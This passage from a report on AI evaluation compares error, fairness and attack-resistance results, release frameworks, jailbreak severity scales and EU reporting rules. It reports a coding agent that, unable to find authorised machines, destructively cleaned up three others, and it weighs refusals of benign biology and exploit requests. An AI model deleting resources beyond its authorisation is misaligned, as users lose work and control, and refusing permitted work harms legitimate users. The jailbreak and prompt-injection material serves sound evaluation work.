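A Pareto improvement on one set of tests may not hold on another. The tests in that part of the Astra card leave out system-level safeguards, so the chart probably misses harmless requests that a classifier would block in the product. In SecureBio's biology test, which had the safeguards on, Astra refused 16.7 percentage points more of the harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol but allowed 3.7 points fewer of the benign ones. Averaging the two success rates would give 82.6% for Sol and 89.1% for Astra, hiding Astra's lower score on benign requests. If benign biology requests outnumbered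 harmful ones by 1,000 to 1, Astra would refuse about 220 more benign requests for each additional harmful one. That could be worthwhile if the harmful requests were about pandemic viruses, or too restrictive if they were about facts in any textbook.

For agents, a tester should also measure how much useful work the agent does during an attack. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a test by Debenedetti and colleagues in which GPT-4o's score for useful work fell from 69% to 45% under prompt injection. An attack can therefore do damage by disrupting the user's task, even if the agent never carries out the attacker's instructions, and an attack success rate alone doesn't measure that damage.

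The need for usefulness is a good reason to report the results side by side, but not to add them up, because a high score for helpfulness could then offset a poor score for resisting jailbreaks.

### Attackers as part of the traffic

People who attack a system send it requests like everyone else. A complete reference distribution would include them, and one average over that distribution would then cover accidents and attacks alike. If *h*(*s*, *x*) is the harm that system *s* does in response to input *x*, the expected harm per request is:

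$$H(s) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_s}\,[h(s,x)]$$

Weighting each failure by how often it happens and how much harm it does is better than pooling test prompts in whatever proportions the tester chose. This weighting is hard to fault as a definition of what a developer should care about.

The difficulty is that the input distribution *D<sub>s</sub>* depends on the system *s*, because attackers choose their inputs according to the system's weaknesses. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 requests is an attack and 1% of attacks succeed, which makes one successful attack per 10 million requests. If an update raises the success rate to 50% and attacks stay equally frequent, the operator would expect one success per 200,000 requests. But if attackers hear about the weakness and attacks become 100 times as common, there will be one success per 2,000 requests.

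Ordinary users also change their habits, but not to make the system fail. Attackers can even adapt within a conversation, so their inputs can't all be listed before the model responds.

The frequency of attacks on a model also depends on other companies' products. In Franco's tests, requests about ransomware and software exploits succeeded more often against Opus 4.8 than against either Fable model, where success rates were near zero. Someone who wanted that kind of help would do better to use Opus 4.8. The developer of a more resistant model might see few such attacks in its records and conclude that they were rare, when the attackers had gone to a weaker model. They could come back if that model became more resistant.

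Attackers can't always aim for a model's weakest point, because they usually want something in particular. Someone who wants ransomware gains nothing from a model's weakness on psychological manipulation. But Fable 5.1's overall rate of 8.19% greatly understates the risk from attackers who do want help with manipulation, because a single persuasive rewording succeeded on 45.6% of the requests in that category.

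Expected harm can still be estimated when attackers choose their targets. Insurers can price burglary cover because burglaries are numerous, mostly unrelated and fairly stable from year to year. Some attacks on AI systems are similar, such as old jailbreaks that people copy from the internet, and an operator can count them in its logs. New attacks are different because one discovery can work on every copy of a model at once, so a quiet year is weak evidence that the next will be quiet.

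A forecast of expected harm needs estimates of how easily the system breaks, how many people will try to break it, and how that number will change if attacks succeed. The first estimate comes from attack tests and the other two mostly from judgement. If a developer publishes only the total expected harm, nobody else can redo the forecast when the number of attackers changes.

### A scale from average to worst case

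Robustness researchers have built measures that range continuously from the average case to the worst case. Rice, Bair and colleagues argue in *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021) that people probably want something in between, since critics find the average case not robust enough and the worst case too focused on rare events.

Both ends of their scale are versions of one formula. Take an input *x*, and suppose that a random change *δ* to it follows a distribution *μ*. If *L* is the loss, the measure for that input is:

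$$\|L\|_q = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mu}\big[L(x+\delta)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

When *q* = 1, this is the ordinary mean. Raising the losses to a higher power gives large ones more influence, and as *q* approaches infinity the result approaches the largest loss. The tester then averages the results over the inputs.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, use a tolerance *ρ* instead. Their measure is the smallest loss that no more than a share *ρ* of the changes exceed:

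$$u(\rho) = \min\big\{u : \Pr_{\delta \sim \mu}[L(x+\delta) > u] \le \rho\big\}$$

With a tolerance of 1%, the tester ignores the worst 1% of changes and reports the largest remaining loss. As the tolerance approaches zero, the measure approaches the worst case. If the loss can only be 0 or 1, an input counts as a failure when the share of its altered versions that fail is greater than the tolerance *ρ*.

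For example, suppose a request has 10,000 equally likely wordings. The system answers 9,000 of them well, with a loss of 0. It makes a small mistake on 990, with a loss of 1, and a serious one on the other 10, with a loss of 100.

| Measure | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | *q* = 1 (mean) | 0.2 |
| | *q* = 2 | 3.2 |
| | *q* = 4 | 17.8 |
| | *q* = 10 | 50.1 |
| | *q* = ∞ (worst case) | 100 |
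| Robey and colleagues | *ρ* = 20% | 0 |
| | *ρ* = 0.5% | 1 |
| | *ρ* = 0.05% | 100 |

For *q* = 2, the mean of the squared losses is (990 × 1² + 10 × 100²)/10,000, or about 10.1, and its square root is about 3.2. For a tolerance of 0.5%, the result is 1 because only 0.1% of wordings have a larger loss.

The tolerance is easier to interpret than *q*. A reader can understand "all but 0.5% of wordings", but a score of 17.8 could describe either this system or one with a loss of 17.8 on every wording. Robey and colleagues also complain that *q* has no clear relation to how robust a system is.

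Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare changes cause much of the loss of accuracy in worst-case training, so a developer who tolerates failures on them may keep more ordinary accuracy. On a standard set of small photographs, their training method beat all the alternatives they tested by six percentage points when the goal was to withstand 99% of small changes. Rice and colleagues developed a better way to estimate their measure at high values of *q*, where random sampling works badly because it rarely finds the few large losses that determine the result. They also found that classifiers that did best at one point on the scale tended to do worse at others, so a score for the middle of the scale can't replace scores for its ends.

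Both measures also depend on the distribution *μ*. Suppose the tester samples wordings differently, so that the 10 serious failures make up 1% of the sample instead of 0.1%. At a tolerance of 0.5%, the result jumps from 1 to 100, although the system and its worst case have not changed. For photographs, a tester can at least choose random changes to each pixel within a fixed limit, but there is no equally natural distribution over all the ways to word a request. Eshra and colleagues encountered the same problem in their work on rare failures.

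An attacker has no reason to follow the tester's distribution. A tolerance therefore suits accidental variation, such as typing errors or camera noise, and possibly attackers who make a few careless attempts, but it is a poor measure of resistance to a skilled attacker. Neither formula measures equal treatment unless the tester applies it to each group separately.

### One verdict without one score

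A developer either releases a model or doesn't, and a buyer usually picks one. Few board members or ministers have time to weigh 40 test results. If nobody gives them a summary, they will make their own, perhaps from whichever number they remember. A composite index at least applies the same published weights to every model. Anyone can check or criticise those weights, which is harder to do when an expert looks at the same results and judges the model acceptable without explaining why.

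Averages have a serious weakness for this purpose, however, because a good result can make up for a bad one. Suppose a tester scores two systems out of 100 on ordinary accuracy, equal treatment and resistance to attack:

| System | Accuracy | Equal treatment | Resistance | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 99 | 97 | 20 | 72 | 20 |
| D | 74 | 72 | 70 | 72 | 70 |

The mean makes the systems look equal, although C is much easier for an attacker to break and D is much less reliable in ordinary use. Reporting the lowest score reveals C's weakness but hides that D gets a quarter of its ordinary answers wrong.

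The scores also have no common unit, and the resistance score depends on the attacker as well as on the system. If resistance made up a third of an index, replacing the original version of Gray Swan's attacker, Shade, with the stronger version would lower Claude Fable 5.1's total by almost 16 points without any change to the model. The resistance score also depends on the judge. When Franco's five judge models classified the same 6,840 suspected successes, one labeled 20.0% of them harmful and another 66.5%.

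An average can mislead even when it covers only attacks. Talluri reports that leading image classifiers' robustness to the worst type of attack was 23.5 percentage points below their average across different types. The figure comes from a single researcher's test of his own software, but robustness to the worst type is expected to be lower than the average.

HELM instead reports seven measures side by side: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. A reader can see that the most accurate model is not always the most robust or the fairest. But HELM leaves the choice between these models to the reader, who may not know how to make it.

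A developer can reach one verdict without merging the scores by setting a separate minimum for each result and releasing the model only if it meets all of them. High accuracy then can't make up for a weakness to attack. However, this rule can reject a model by chance. If a model good enough for release has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. The minimums also involve value judgements, as weights do, but each minimum concerns one kind of failure, so people can argue about it without first agreeing how many wrong answers are as bad as one successful attack.

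A verdict can also rest on a written argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does this for a different question from the three considered here, the risk that its models pursue harmful aims of their own. The Opus 5.5 card summarises the report's overall assessment by calling the risk of catastrophic harm "low". Eight claims support that assessment, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that Anthropic has considered enough ways things could go wrong. Each claim has its own section and evidence.

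Someone who doubts one of the eight claims can check its evidence and ask whether the verdict would hold without that claim. With an index, they could only ask whether a component should have a smaller weight. But there is no formula for combining judgements such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", and two careful reviewers might reach different verdicts from the same claims. This kind of argument is also a poor way to rank companies, especially when each company writes its own. An index would give more consistent answers, but only because its weights are fixed in advance, whether or not they are right.

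## Which decisions should each kind of evidence settle?

Ordinary error rates mainly show whether a system is good enough for a task and how much of its work people need to check. Fairness results show which groups of people it can serve well enough. Attack results help decide what data, tools and powers the system should have and who should be able to use it.

### Ordinary errors and human checking

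Suppose a system makes errors on a share *e* of its tasks, each error costs *v*, and a reviewer catches a share *r* of the errors. Reviewing every task saves money only if one review costs less than:

$$c = e\,r\,v$$

Suppose a system makes errors in 0.5% of its news summaries, each error costs $1, and a reviewer catches 90% of errors. Reviewing a summary is then worth less than half a cent. Nobody can check a summary for that little, so the company has to accept the errors or not use the system. If the system summarises contracts instead and an error costs $500, a review is worth up to $2.25, or up to $6.75 if the error rate is 1.5%.

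This calculation uses the average harm per error, which can hide a few very harmful ones. In its July simulation of coding work inside the company, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one case, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others, and some work may have been lost. OpenAI described the rate of such behaviour as low but still advised users to supervise the agent, particularly on long tasks.

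Checking only the risky actions takes less work than checking every action. OpenAI found that, in its simulated workplaces, its policy on when to ask the user for confirmation cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra leaked data about as often with the policy (4.5%) as without it (4.3%), so a company worried about leaks would do better to limit what Astra can read or send.

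### Fairness results and who the system serves

The customer-service assistant in the earlier example had an error rate of 1% in English and 12% in Somali. The company could keep using it in English and send Somali requests, which are only 2% of the total, to staff who speak the language. Refusing Somali requests would also remove the assistant's errors in Somali from the statistics, but it would leave Somali speakers worse off.

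The company needs to decide in advance what error rate is too high. Suppose it sets a ceiling of 3% for every group. The 95% interval for Somali starts at about 8%, which is already above the ceiling, so the company can act without more testing. A ceiling protects people from bad service but still allows some groups to get worse service than others, so the company may also want to limit the gap between groups.

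Unequal results can also be unlawful when a system helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in their 1978 hiring guidelines. The rule generally treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If a screening tool passes 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio is 76%, and the employer may have to show that the tool is necessary for the job. The rule is only a guide, because the ratio can fall below 80% by chance in a small sample. If 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women pass, the ratio is 60%, but with so few applicants this is weak evidence of adverse impact.

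In April 2025, the US president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results alone, although private claimants could still bring them. British law has no numerical threshold. Courts ask whether a practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and, if so, whether it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

Developers shouldn't apply the four-fifths rule to accuracy. The assistant's accuracy in Somali is 88%, which is 89% of its accuracy in English, so it would pass even though Somali speakers get 12 times as many errors as English speakers.

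### How the cheaper system becomes the more expensive one

The two systems from the example of blended reporting can be compared by cost:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error rate | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 5% |
| Cost of errors in a million summaries of trusted text, at $1 each | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Losses from 1,000 attacks on an email agent, at $10,000 per success | $4,000,000 | $500,000 |

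A is the better choice for summaries and B for email. The company can make these choices without a good forecast of the number of attacks. If the email agent also handles a million ordinary tasks at $1 per error, B's extra errors cost $10,000. Each attack costs $3,500 more on average with A, so B is cheaper if there are at least three attacks.

B may still be too expensive to use as an email agent, since it loses $500,000. Limiting the agent's powers can help more than changing the model. If a cap on payments reduced the loss from each successful attack to $1,000, A would lose $400,000, which is less than B loses without the cap.

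The example so far assumes that the number of attacks is fixed. Suppose instead that the agent faces *N*<sub>0</sub> = 1,000 attacks a month from people who would try anyway, and that each success attracts *g* extra attacks the next month. If attacks succeed at rate *s*, the number of attacks in month *t* + 1 is:

$$N_{t+1} = N_0 + g\,s\,N_t$$

If *gs* is less than 1, the number of attacks settles at *N*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *gs*). With two extra attacks per success, A would eventually face 5,000 attacks and lose $20 million a month, while B would face about 1,110 and lose about $556,000. A's losses would be 36 times B's, compared with 8 times when the number of attacks was fixed.

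With three extra attacks per success, *gs* is 1.2 for A, and attacks on it would keep growing until the company intervened or attackers ran out of targets. Attacks on B would still level off at about 1,180 a month. An attack test can estimate *s*, but nobody knows *g* before release, which is a reason to prefer B even if few people are attacking the system today.

### Low stakes and high stakes

*Low-Stakes Alignment*, a 2021 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes when average performance is enough. A setting is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average performance over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The developer can then correct new kinds of error before they do much damage.

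Summarising trusted text is a low-stakes task. If A produces a million summaries a month and its error rate doubles for a week before anyone notices, the extra errors cost a little over $1,000. In a high-stakes setting, one failure may be irreversible, so retraining the system afterwards would come too late. A good average over past decisions is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe enough.

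The presence of an attacker doesn't determine which kind of setting it is. Someone who tricks a chatbot into insulting them has done little harm, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol may have destroyed work with no attacker involved. But attackers can make small failures add up quickly. If one malicious email works on thousands of agents within an hour, the operator has no time to collect data and retrain, even if each failure alone would be tolerable.

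### Expected loss and worst-case planning

Expected loss weights each possible loss by its probability. Worst-case planning ignores the probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Suppose letting an agent make payments would save a company $200,000 a year but give the agent access to an account with $50 million. The company expects one skilled attack a year, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of emptying the account. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, so a company that considers only expected loss should grant access. A worst-case planner would refuse, because losing $50 million is much worse than forgoing $200,000.

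The expected-loss calculation depends on a probability that the company can't measure. If the chance of a successful attack were above 1 in 250, the expected loss would exceed the savings. By the rule of three, the company would need 750 independent failed attacks, each as skilled as the real one, to be 95% confident that the chance was lower than that. Even an accurate probability might not justify the risk, since a $50 million loss could bankrupt the company.

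The company could instead give the agent a separate account that never holds more than $100,000. If the agent could still do the same work, the company would gain more than it lost even if an attacker emptied the account once a year. It would no longer need to know very precisely how likely such an attack is.

### Objections to worst-case planning

Worst-case planning can greatly hinder people who pose no threat. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run, including for people who defend computer systems. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous. It completed 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for approved defenders. A planner who looks only at the worst attack would ignore the work that defenders outside the programme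 can't do.

Letting any successful attack stop a release would also block every current model. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic argued that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Anthropic was defending its own product, but testers do keep finding jailbreaks in leading models, so the rule would block safer and more dangerous models alike.

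Refusing to release a model can have its own worst case. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI argues that access to the model gives defenders a chance to fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued more generally that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. He still supported special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

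The choice of scenarios can be arbitrary too, since someone can nearly always imagine a worse one. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says that setting clear thresholds for extreme cyber risk is inherently difficult. For Astra, OpenAI considered a self-spreading exploit for a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system with multibillion-dollar consequences. These choices are sensible, but a safeguard that works well against them might fail in other scenarios. OpenAI shares the details of its biological scenarios only with selected outsiders, so most critics can't check whether it chose well.

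These are good objections to using worst-case planning for every decision, but they have less force against using it to limit irreversible losses. A company can choose between models for routine work by comparing their expected losses, and still refuse to give either model access to an account whose loss would ruin the company.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide on releases

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can't release a model that reaches the High level of a dangerous capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. Astra was the first model it placed at that level, for cybersecurity.

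OpenAI uses capability tests to determine whether it needs strong safeguards, and attack tests to help determine whether it has them. The company collects the evidence on safeguards in a separate report, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject.

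OpenAI released Astra even though 8.5% of the static cybersecurity jailbreaks got past the model's own refusals. That can be reasonable because the product has other safeguards. If a classifier missed 10% of attacks and its mistakes were unrelated to the model's, only 0.85% of those jailbreaks would get past both. If the classifier missed every jailbreak that the model failed to refuse, the rate would still be 8.5%. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared mistakes less likely, but only a test of the whole system can show how well this works.

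The "sufficiently minimize" standard has no numeric threshold, so outsiders can't tell what attack result would have stopped the release. The standard can also depend on competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026.

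*Constitutional Classifiers* explains that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the release of more capable models if safeguards could reduce the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic researchers later tested such classifiers for more than 1,700 hours. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is useful evidence about universal jailbreaks, but an attacker who needs the answer to only one question could succeed with a much narrower jailbreak.

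Safeguards also affect who gets access to a model. Anthropic at first limited its Mythos-class model to a handful of organisations because it considered existing safeguards insufficient. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find, and to detect and shut down those that succeeded, but it didn't expect to prevent them all.

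OpenAI also varies access by user, with stricter refusals for accounts it considers high-risk and looser ones for approved defenders. Each arrangement needs its own attack results. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's classifier coverage from May 2025 to April 2026. The classifiers could not have blocked anything in those chats, however well they had done in tests.

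### How severe is a jailbreak?

Attack success rates usually ignore severity, so developers also grade how much harm a jailbreak could do.

OpenAI first checks how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocks. If it unlocks some, OpenAI uses a cybersecurity benchmark of exploit development to measure how much worse the model performs while jailbroken. A jailbreak that leaves the model unable to write a working exploit is less serious than one that preserves its full ability. Four outside companies that tested Astra found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria. But OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches that produced help with exploits, and it added protections against them.

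After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

| Score | What it measures | When it is lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond tools they already have | Existing tools can do the same |
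| Breadth | How many different attack tasks it works on | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily attackers can get hold of it | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is level 0 regardless of its other scores. Otherwise, Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level. This total has the same weakness as other blended scores: a jailbreak that gives experts a very dangerous ability could get a moderate total if it is narrow and hard to find. Anthropic partly corrects for this by letting reviewers raise the level but never lower it. For example, they could raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used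 software.

A jailbreak's severity level can change over time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe if no other tool could find the flaw yet, but today it is at level 0 because every scanner can detect it. A secret jailbreak can also quickly become more severe if someone publishes it.

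Judging a jailbreak's severity by what it adds to existing tools makes sense for a single decision, but it could lower the standard over many releases. Once several developers have released models with a dangerous ability, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in the next model scores zero for capability gain, even if attackers with all these models can do far more damage than before.

Anthropic intends to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond to new jailbreaks. It promises to start deploying protections against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple banks or power grids, as soon as it confirms their severity. A shared scale could also help governments decide when to intervene. The scale alone would not have settled the dispute over Fable 5, because Anthropic and the government would still have had to agree on how much the reported bypass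 added to what attackers could already do.

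## What do laws and reporting templates require?

The European Union's AI Act treats ordinary errors, differences between groups and attacks separately, but the rules that would require companies to report all three to buyers don't apply yet. In the United States, the main federal framework is voluntary. Researchers have proposed several templates for reporting test results, but each omits information readers need to tell the three kinds of result apart.

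### EU rules for high-risk systems

The Act's strictest product rules cover systems it classes as high-risk, such as tools that screen job applicants. *Article 15*, in the European Commission's text, requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It distinguishes accidents from attacks, much as engineers do. One paragraph requires the systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise when people use them. Another requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit weaknesses to change what a system does.

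The paragraph on attacks clearly fits prompt injection. It fits jailbreaks less well, because the attacker is often a customer who is authorized to use the product.

The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what a provider must tell the companies that use its system. One item covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and another covers performance for particular groups of people but applies only "when appropriate". The first item requires metrics for accuracy but does not mention an attack success rate or an attempt budget. A provider might try to satisfy that item by giving an accuracy figure and stating that the system passed security tests. But the provider must also disclose known circumstances that could affect the expected level of cybersecurity. If it knows that its safeguards usually fail after 100 attempts, it would arguably have to say so.

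The technical documentation that providers prepare for regulators is more detailed. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires it to include both the overall expected accuracy and the accuracy for specific groups. If the customer-service assistant in the earlier example were a high-risk system, its provider would have to report its accuracy for Somali as well as overall. The documentation must also cover possible discriminatory impacts and cybersecurity measures, and explain why the chosen metrics suit the system. A provider that relied on one blended score would have to justify that choice to the regulator, though its customers might never see the explanation.

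None of this is binding yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

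One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. The Act does not specify how to measure robustness or how many attacks a system should withstand, so providers need standards for these details. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is also legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The unfinished standards could still require separate results for ordinary errors and for attacks, each with its test conditions.

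### EU rules for the most capable models

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). These rules cover models with "systemic risk", meaning that their reach or abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules a year after they took effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

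Article 55 also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and the computers it runs on. This is separate from resistance to jailbreaks, since a developer could protect a model's files perfectly from theft while any user could still use a jailbreak to get dangerous help from the model.

Annex XI of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists evaluation results and adversarial testing as separate items in the documents a developer must prepare. The evaluation item covers results, criteria and metrics. The adversarial testing item covers the measures the developer took to carry out the testing, so a developer could describe its attackers at length without giving a success rate comparable with another company's. Annex XI has no separate item for differences between groups, although systemic risk can include harm to fundamental rights. The Act also treats the information as confidential,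 so buyers depend on what developers choose to publish in their system cards.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission released in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a Model Report before releasing a model. The report gives the results of the evaluations that bear on systemic risk, explains how testers ran and scored them, and includes random samples of inputs and outputs. It also compares the level of risk when safeguards are in place with the level when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. These requirements would prevent several of the misreadings that system cards allow.

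*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has a narrower purpose than a system card. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". A Model Report could show how much a model might help someone build a weapon, but a company that has built an email assistant on that model would still have to find out how often the assistant makes mistakes.

### NIST and outside auditors

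The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven traits of a trustworthy system, including validity and reliability, security and resilience, and fairness with harmful bias managed. Organisations that follow it evaluate and document these traits separately, then weigh them against each other for the intended use. This is close to reporting the results side by side and explaining an overall judgement in words.

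The framework is voluntary and leaves the choice of tests to the organisation, so a developer could follow it internally and still publish only one percentage. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that neither the framework nor the AI Act gives auditors a working specification for a robustness audit.

Outside auditors may soon check more of this work, because six US companies promised in December 2026 to use them. An auditor with access to test records could find out whether an attacker had one attempt or 200, and whether safeguards were on. Readers will benefit only if the auditor publishes those details. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that when developers share non-public information with outside assessors, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence what the assessors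 publish.

Brundage and colleagues propose standard audit reports that give the scope, conclusions, reasoning and level of assurance. They define four levels, from the best of current practice to an audit that could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two aren't feasible yet. The level describes how far readers can trust the auditor's conclusions, not how safe the model is, so a highly trustworthy audit could conclude that a model is easy to break.

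Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. This would be especially useful for attack results, because one new attack technique can suddenly make a reassuring result obsolete, while an ordinary error rate may drift as users change their habits.

### What the reporting templates cover

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, mainly to show how well a model works for different groups of people. Their template has fields for intended use, test data, metrics and the uncertainty of the results. It also calls for results broken down by single attributes and by combinations, such as age together with gender, which would help expose the hidden subgroup failures described earlier. The template has no field for an attacker, which was less of a problem for the image and text classifiers of the time than it is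 for an assistant that reads emails from strangers.

Later templates give more attention to misuse. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report that meets it states the threat model, the number of test items, the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the number of runs and the uncertainty. It also explains how the developer checked any automated grader and what result would have changed the conclusion. This last requirement is especially useful because it lets readers see whether any plausible result could have stopped a release.

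STREAM is a good guide to reporting what a model can do, but it has no field for how many tries an attacker gets at defeating the safeguards. A report could meet the requirement by listing ten runs of a benchmark, without testing a single jailbreak. STREAM also has no field for results by group, which would matter little for weapons tests but a lot for most products. McCaslin and colleagues think the checklist could easily be extended to other dangerous abilities, such as cyberattacks.

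A test result can mean very different things depending on the model's safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) calls on developers to publish results from both before and after they add safety measures, and illustrates why with four older models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on a test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it scored only 45% on the knowledge test. Judged by knowledge scores alone, GPT-4o and o1 would seem equally dangerous, while the compliance rates alone would not show that a failure of o1's safeguards would matter much more than a failure of Gemini's.

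*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a template for reporting the circumstances of a test, including who did it, who paid, how much time and computing power the testers had, and whether they tested the system with or without safeguards. The paper reviews 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025. Thirteen had no information about access and resources, and none covered them fully. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a test that found no failures involved a month of expert attacks or an afternoon of casual ones. Audit cards leave the details of each test to other templates, so a company would also need something like STREAM.

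The evaluation cards that Reuel and colleagues released in June 2026 address a different problem, which is that readers often can't trace a score to the test behind it. Each result has a path from a family of tests down to the benchmark, the part of the benchmark and the metric. For example, GPT-5's score of 99.4% on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500, within a multi-benchmark index from Artificial Analysis. Such a path could also show that a "safety score" mixed refusal tests with tests of harmful language.

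The project also collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as how much randomness the model used. For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one organisation had reported a result, so readers usually have nothing to check a score against. Reporting these basic settings would not be enough for an attack test, because two tests could match on all of them while one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed 100.

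The October 2026 requirements from Owotogbe and colleagues come closest to separating the three kinds of result. Under these requirements, auditors should state whether an audit covers attacks, accidental changes such as noisy data, or both. They should also compare robustness across relevant groups and check whether a change that improved robustness made accuracy or fairness worse. The requirements draw on 74 studies, and the 128 practitioners who rated them agreed with most of them. But only about 8% of invitees responded to the survey, and nobody has yet tested whether the requirements improve real audits.

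The table compares the main requirements of the four templates that set out what a report should contain:

| Information | Model cards | Audit cards | STREAM | Robustness audit requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the inputs | Yes | Left to other templates | Partly, through an example | Yes |
| Results by group | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Threat model | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Safeguards during the test | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
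| Attempt budget | No | Partly, as time and computing power | No | No |
| Uncertainty or limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The most important omission is the attempt budget, or how long the attacker keeps trying. Owotogbe and colleagues leave it out when they define a threat model as what an attacker knows and can do. Yet repeated attempts can raise the attack success rate many times over, as they did for Claude Opus 4.5. Reports should also state whether each percentage is a share of attempts or of scenarios.

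A developer could fix this without a new template by stating beside each result the source of the inputs, the unit counted, the safeguards and, for attacks, the attempt budget. The number of attempts is rarely sensitive, but some other details of attacks are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving those details to an independent body, which can then confirm in the report that it has seen them.

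### A specimen report

This example is for an invented email assistant that a company plans to give its staff. The assistant summarises messages, drafts replies and can send them. The numbers are made up, and the intervals are 95% Wilson intervals calculated from them. Before testing, the company decided that no language should have an error rate above 3%.

| Ordinary errors | |
|---|---|
| Population | Summaries and drafts that staff requested in October, excluding emails with attachments |
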